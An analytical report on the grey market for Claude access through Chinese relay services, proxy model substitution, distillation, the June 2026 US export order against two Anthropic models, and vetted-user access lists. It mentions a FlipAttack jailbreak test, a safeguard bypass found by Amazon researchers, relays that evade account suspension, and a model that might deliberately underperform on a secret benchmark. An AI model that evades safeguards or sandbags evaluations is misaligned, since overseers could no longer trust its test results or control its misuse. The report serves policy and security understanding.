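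Stations can also make money by delivering a cheaper model than the customer ordered, or by selling records of what customers ask and what Claude answers. Chinese developers call the combination "one fish, three meals", and several told Qian that the records bring in the real profit. Records from a coding tool include long working sessions on real software, which another AI developer could use to train a model.

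### What the buyers get

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, investigated whether unofficial services deliver the models they sell. They identified 17 of these proxies but tested only three in depth, although Qian writes that they audited 17.

The researchers found the services through academic papers. Of the papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences, 2,113 had published code, and 92 of those projects used a commercial language model. In 21 of the 92, the code sent requests to an unofficial service instead of the developer's own. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of these services, found more papers and services, and continued until nothing new appeared. They identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity,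 and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each of three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They sent the same questions with the same settings to these 24 offerings and to the official APIs, and repeated each experiment three times.

The largest gap was in medicine. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three services. It also scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services on a test of legal reasoning. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, service E averaged only 2.64 points below the official models and service A 9.81 points below. But on the mathematics test, A scored 40 points below the official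 model when it was supposed to be supplying Gemini-2.5-pro.

To find out which model was really answering, the researchers used a fingerprinting method, LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. It failed to match the advertised model in 11 of the 24 cases:

| Model sold | Service | Model the replies resembled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
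| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which does less reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier DeepSeek version |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model |

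In the first six cases, the seller seems to have been saving money. In the last four, the replies resembled a larger or newer model from the same company, which is unlikely to give the customer lower quality. Such a substitution can still be profitable, because service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash.

In a trial with six endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, the method was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 offerings would produce fewer than one false positive on average. The two GPT-5 cases are still puzzling, because the supposed GPT-5 at A and E scored only 2 to 8 points below the real one on competition mathematics, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. Either the fingerprints were wrong or the services sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to a cheaper model.

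Qian cites the 37% medical score as evidence of model swapping, but the fingerprints do not support that reading, because LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services. A customer who checked only the model's identity would therefore have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services supplied the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to cut costs.

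The audit is weaker evidence about the trade in cheap Claude access. It included no Claude model, and some of the worst offerings it tested were not cheap. Service A charged the full official price for GPT-5, and Service H charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini. Price did not predict how much accuracy customers lost, although 24 offerings are too few to rule out a modest relationship. A customer who pays a tenth of the official price for Claude has good reason to suspect a substitute, but no comparable test has measured how often customers get one.

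Unofficial access can also distort safety research. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised with the FlipAttack technique and scored how harmful the replies were. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the three proxy services. A researcher without official access who ran this test through a proxy would conclude that the model was safer than it is. Most researchers whose papers relied on these services work in regions such as China, where companies restrict access, so country bans probably caused some of the unreliable results.

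### What a relay hides from the provider

When a transfer station forwards a request to Claude, Anthropic's systems receive the text and can refuse to answer. Qian argues that the proxy operator, not the provider, controls how the model runs for the station's users, but this is true only when the station substitutes another model.

The station hides who is asking, and it may spread one customer's requests over many accounts. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across conversations, and it once exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam because their prompts were similar. Somebody who split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and sent them through a station would leave a much fainter pattern. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, warns that mixing traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms can make malicious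 activity hard to detect.

Relay stations also make account suspension, a provider's main sanction, less effective. Suspension normally cuts off the person who misused the account, but a station's customer just moves to another account in the pool. Qian writes that sellers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban. Criminals in countries that Anthropic serves could use the same stations, so relays weaken controls meant for criminals anywhere in the world.

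The provider's greatest commercial worry is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories ran coordinated distillation campaigns and that one proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. A White House memo of 23 April described "industrial-scale" campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The News International reports that in mid-June Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distillation on a massive scale. The US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint warning in September.

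Qian objects that Washington and Anthropic treat the proxies as a tool built for a few laboratories, when most of the customers are students, programmers and hobbyists who want a better or cheaper assistant. A count of 20,000 fake accounts is therefore weak evidence of how much distillation took place. The two views are compatible, because a laboratory could hide its requests among those of ordinary customers or later buy the records of their sessions.

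Some evidence points to a trade in such records. Collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. China's Ministry of State Security says some stations secretly keep users' data and resell it to AI developers for training, but it named no station or buyer, and it wanted to discourage people from using such services. Qian concludes that systematic harvesting remains unverified.

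Team Cymru's traffic records do not settle the matter either. Over eight days in late August, 17 relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not read the messages. Programming tools would produce similar figures, because they resend the earlier conversation and parts of the customer's files with each request and receive comparatively short replies. A laboratory that wanted Claude's outputs would have more reason to ask short questions that produce long answers.

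### Beijing's view of the trade

The Chinese government also controls AI services. Companies must file a public generative AI service with the authorities if it could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months. Another 955 applications that use a filed model through an API had registered, and these must show users the model's name and filing number. A station selling Claude has no filing number to show because Anthropic does not offer the model in China.

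This makes most transfer stations illegal in China, whatever the position of their customers, but small ones usually escape punishment. In spring 2026 Qian judged that Beijing was not especially motivated to stop developers from using advanced American models. The likely reason, based on WIRED's reporting, is that a government that wants a strong software industry gains from letting programmers use better tools. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, and Qian estimated that the Chinese models were six to nine months behind.

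Beijing's tone changed somewhat on June 8, when the Ministry of State Security publicly warned about relay services (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (Wang, 2026) gives a fuller account and lists four dangers: relay services may leak or sell users' data, pass off weak models as strong ones, plant malicious code, or send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose state secrets.

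The ministry acknowledged that relays were cheap and convenient and filled a gap in the market, and it did not tell people to stop using them. It advised users to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from what they send and change their passwords regularly. It also mentioned a campaign by the internet regulator against abuses in AI applications. The ministry was mainly concerned about what Chinese users send abroad, whereas Anthropic is trying to control what they receive. A campaign against leaks could close some relays, but it would also suit Beijing if the trade continued through operators it trusted.

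### Whether enforcement has worked since June 2026

Anthropic argues that its checks disrupt the trade even if they cannot end it. Michael Aciman, a spokesperson, told WIRED that the company uses a range of evolving detection systems, including identity verification, and has worked to detect and disrupt the proxy networks that serve China. Even Qian, a critic, accepts that blocking raises the cost of access, but she objects that this creates a profitable business for anyone who can lower it.

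The company stepped up enforcement that summer. According to Xinzhiyuan, from late June to early July it closed many accounts in certain regions without notice, including subscriptions customers had paid for directly. In early July the company said it would keep updating its detection systems with its partners. Xinzhiyuan expected it to pursue foreign subsidiaries and cloud routes as well as relays. China Newsweek had already asked in June whether the grey trade was ending.

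Later reports suggest that it was not. In September Team Cymru said it had confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and its count later passed 80,000. In October IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a rapidly expanding market. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported from an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

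None of this evidence measures growth precisely. Team Cymru's higher count may come from a longer search, and many of the servers may be small ones that programmers run for themselves and their friends. IANS was relaying another report, so its account and The Information's may not be independent. But the trade would be unlikely to occupy a fifth of an office building in the capital by October if Anthropic had seriously damaged it in July.

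Enforcement may have had more effect on large companies than on transfer stations. Ant and ByteDance have foreign subsidiaries and contracts that Anthropic and Microsoft can examine. According to Xinzhiyuan, the biggest technology companies rarely use transfer stations, because the operator could read their code and business plans. A station is therefore a worse substitute for a company that loses its subsidiary's account than for a student. No published figures show how many large companies have lost access since July.

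Prices would be the best test of Anthropic's claim. If account closures and identity checks were making accounts scarce, stations would have to pay more for them and the discount would shrink. The rate of 0.07 advertised in June was at least as low as the price Qian reported in the spring, which was a tenth of the official one. However, the service sold at the advertised rate may not be the real Claude, and there is no comparable figure from after the July closures.

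The stations' servers are also scattered. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, none of which held more than about 11%. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which can block them, but an operator who loses one address can rent another.

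## The US order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government ended foreign use of Anthropic's two newest models in one evening, but only because Anthropic switched them off for Americans as well. Some Chinese customers were still getting around the company's ban on them in October, despite more than a year of added checks.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are versions of one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release the model (Freifeld, 2026).

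On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that, until further notice, the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This in effect created an allowlist with nobody on it, because foreigners could use the models only once the Commerce Department had granted a licence, and it had not yet granted any.

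### From the letter to the cut-off

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Legion LegalTech, a customer that later sued the government, alleged that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

The programmer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m., after Anthropic announced it was removing the model. He then ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 last replied just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, he got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

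At least one customer therefore kept access for more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, about three hours past the alleged deadline. The log covers a single account, so Anthropic may have cut off others sooner. The 90-minute figure is also often repeated but uncertain. The law firm HSF Kramer gives it without a source. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also gives it, but that firm represented Legion. Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately. Even so, the cut-off was fast. By comparison, Iran's gateway took a little over two hours to stop nearly all foreign traffic on 8 January.

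Anthropic could not work out in that time which customers the order barred. Under the export rules, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A French citizen with US permanent residence could therefore use Fable 5, but a French exchange student could not. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and immigration status. It had begun asking selected users for identity documents in April, but most customers had never shown one. Even a document might not have been enough, because driving licences in most states do not record citizenship, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

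Business accounts were even harder to screen for nationality, because the customer is a company and Anthropic may know nothing about the employee using the model. Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign staff could also reach the models indirectly, through internal tools, automated agents or software that chooses a model by itself.

Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses that evening, which would have removed most foreign users. But the block would have missed foreigners inside the United States and anyone using a VPN, and the order made no allowance for errors. Checking each user's nationality would have required an identity system that Anthropic had not built. Shutting off the models for everyone took hours and was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

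### A licence requirement in a private letter

Export controls usually work through published lists of goods, countries and companies. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without a draft rule or public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

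The method also involves fewer officials. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

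Neither power fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Four members of Congress, two from each party, pointed out that the statute requires interagency and public-notice steps before the department identifies an emerging technology. They asked whether officials had taken those steps in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's testimony suggests that officials had not.

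### Whether answering a question exports a model

The order applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed export doctrine. Under this doctrine, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who gives controlled designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa is treated as having exported them to India.

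The doctrine applies only when technology is released, and lawyers dispute whether a person who types a question into Claude receives any. The model's weights are the clearest example of such technology, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the files, not ordinary users. The government's legal claim was therefore strongest over a small number of staff and much weaker over the general public.

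Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could count as technology. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Working attack code might qualify, but most of what Claude writes would not. To justify a total ban on this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any class of answers or any controlled item they would help someone develop.

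A third possibility is that access to the running model is itself an export. But BIS concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes bills to confirm a power an agency already claims.

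The Harvard Law Review essay predicts the department will argue that access to Claude gives away some of the underlying technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The distillation argument would also apply to Anthropic's other capable models, which the government left available to foreigners.

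Rozenshtein judged the legal framework "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review, writing after they had seen which powers Lutnick cited, were more doubtful. Sanctions law might have been a better basis for controlling a service, since the Treasury already bars some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and a lawyer could argue that Claude's answers qualify.

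### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction blocking enforcement in the meantime.

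Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had gone beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also raised the informational-materials argument.

The government lifted the controls a week after the filing, and Legion dropped the suit. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court decided that question, and the government can avoid a ruling the same way next time by withdrawing such an order before a court is likely to reach the merits.

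Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing over an earlier Pentagon decision. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may have got the company a faster and better result than litigation would have.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused. Kessler told Congress that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risk of the model spreading.

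Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 kept little of this ability from China. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

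Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its tests. But it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said that this centre assesses such risks for the department.

The government could still argue that nobody knew on 12 June what else someone might do with the bypass. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts investigated, but a poor one for barring foreign nationals, because an American criminal could use the same bypass.

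Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. These events make the suspicion of retaliation understandable and the lack of a transparent process more troubling, though officials withdrew the controls within three weeks.

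### How access came back

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. The department kept its restrictions on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the approved users as major US firms and government agencies.

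Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. It had few users, and Anthropic already knew which organisations they worked for, so the department could approve those organisations by name. The exemption also covered foreign employees, so nobody had to check the nationality of each person who logged in. Fable 5 had a huge number of users, most of them unidentified, and it returned only when the government stopped requiring Anthropic to separate Americans from foreigners.

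Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own apps and API, and promised to bring it back to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

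According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's third letter records Anthropic's commitments to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He did not define a breach or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

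The order also gave the government leverage over other developers. A presidential order of 2 June had asked them to voluntarily submit new models for review. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary users too.

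Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale would account for what an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the method works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale could have helped in June, when the two sides drew opposite conclusions about the danger from the same report.

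None of these changes would help Anthropic distinguish Americans from foreign nationals. The Axios article *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear what the company had done to address the department's concern about foreign nationals.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect citizenship and nationality data, and presumes that the company did so to comply with the order. Anthropic denies any link. One of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, said the identity checks were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

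The policy allows less than a general nationality check. According to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies, Anthropic may record the information on identity documents it requests from some users, which includes nationality if the document is a passport. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) says the new policy, in force since 8 July, covers only consumer accounts, not business accounts or developers using the API. If the government repeated the June order, Anthropic would probably have to switch off the model for everyone again, unless it has since built a much broader system.

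### Customers and allies

Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to another company's model, so the shutdown did far less economic damage than Iran's. Switching still took work, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their software for any tool that might still call the suspended models and to check whether their contracts and data rules allowed a substitute. Spencer Fane found a gap in typical contracts, which provide service credits for short outages and let customers cancel after very long ones. An 18-day suspension by government order fell between the two. The firm now recommends that customers ask suppliers for a plan to move to a different model.

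The order also cut off close US allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading government tester of frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating the two models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, said Europe could not keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", according to the policy research institute CEPA.

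Kerry compares the reaction to the one in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Kerry, then acting commerce secretary, recalls President Obama reassuring Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European distrust of American technology companies lasted long after Washington tightened its surveillance rules. Kerry expects the June order to add to that distrust, even though it was brief. He counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. The order can explain only part of that spending, because many governments had sought more independence before June.

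Five days after his first letter, Lutnick pitched the "trusted partners" scheme that leaders discussed at the G7 summit. CEPA says cooperation with allies may be the only realistic way to control access, but warns that governments would have to compete for places on a list that Washington could change at any time.

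## Lists of vetted users: Project Glasswing, GPT-5.6 and the US review framework

AI developers were already keeping lists of trusted users when Lutnick proposed a list of trusted allies. A developer using such a list gives only approved customers access to a finished model. It can check each customer before granting access, so it avoids the problem Anthropic faced on 12 June, when the company had to sort a huge number of existing users in one evening. During 2026, the US government gained a growing say in who went on these lists.

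### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model, Claude Mythos Preview, as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. (Mythos 5, the model in the June order, came out two months later.)

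Anthropic chose the participants. It named 11 outside launch partners, all American, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in free use.

According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Anthropic soon planned to add 70 organisations to the list, but the White House opposed this, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The government raised the second objection as a customer that did not want to compete for capacity, not out of concern about misuse.

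Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations on 2 June. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. The reason officials changed their minds is unclear. The new members were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined.

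Glasswing was therefore open to foreign participants, but ten days later foreign users were barred from Mythos 5. The exemption of 26 June restored access for listed organisations and their foreign staff.

Anthropic judged applicants partly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Persistence may also have helped, as organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic was still working on a formal application programme.

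By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them, which weakens the case for quickly admitting more users just to look for flaws. But the company also expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, so a list of 200 could give only a small share of them a head start.

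### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the government asked. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traces the request to the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. A source told Axios that the offices stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, which OpenAI's announcement did not name. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each one, a condition OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states more mildly that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI proposed names and officials could object to them. In early August, Tech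 Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* noted that the criteria for choosing approved organisations were still unpublished.

OpenAI thought the model was less dangerous than the restriction implied. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, its strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company objected that government approval of users kept good tools from defenders and foreign partners, and said it should not "become the long-term default". It accepted the restriction because it thought this was the fastest way to a general release.

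The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that everyone would get the model two days later. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI began expanding the preview worldwide in the meantime. The restriction had lasted 13 days. Axios's coverage mentions no flaw that OpenAI had to fix during that time, so it is hard to judge how much the delay improved security.

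### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump had signed an order on reviewing such models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, tests models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

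The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. GPT-5.6 went through much the same sequence before the framework existed. OpenAI previewed it with officials for about a month, then with approved companies for 13 days.

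The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could extend access to organisations that would struggle to lobby a developer for it.

One clause of the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore creates no licensing requirement itself, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing one on Anthropic under export law ten days later.

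### Whether the review amounts to a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive research institute, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps amount to licensing when taken together. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but says that in combination they let the president decide the standards for new models, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that turns down a "voluntary" request. In June, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had made a more cautious version of this argument, warning that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet.

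The administration rejects this description. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that officials had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

The official is right that the order did not oblige OpenAI to wait for approval. But the reply leaves out that BIS could have sent OpenAI a letter like Anthropic's if it had gone ahead. The critics' best evidence includes David Sacks's statement that officials imposed the controls on Anthropic only after it refused a request. One case does not establish a policy, and OpenAI had been cooperating with officials since before that order. Still, a company may wait for approval if it thinks a repeat is likely enough to be worth avoiding, and the head of BIS encouraged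 that belief when he reminded Congress of the "tools at our disposal".

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. His main worry is favouritism. In his hypothetical example, the administration secretly approves the Republican National Committee for early access before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Voters could not detect this while the list stayed secret.

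### What officials have published about the framework

The White House has published the order but not the framework. Officials went over the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials planned to give details only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unreleased on 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October. No later publication is known.

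Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, after which nobody could restrict the model to a list of users.

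The public still does not know who the trusted partners are or whether foreign governments can qualify. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry the rules will entrench the biggest companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the United States cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

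There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to deliberately score badly on them. That does not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners, since an applicant that knows it needs a security certificate, for example, can get one.

### Applying for access now

Anthropic does publish criteria for its own list. On 6 October it launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users its most capable models with fewer blocks on security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

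| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
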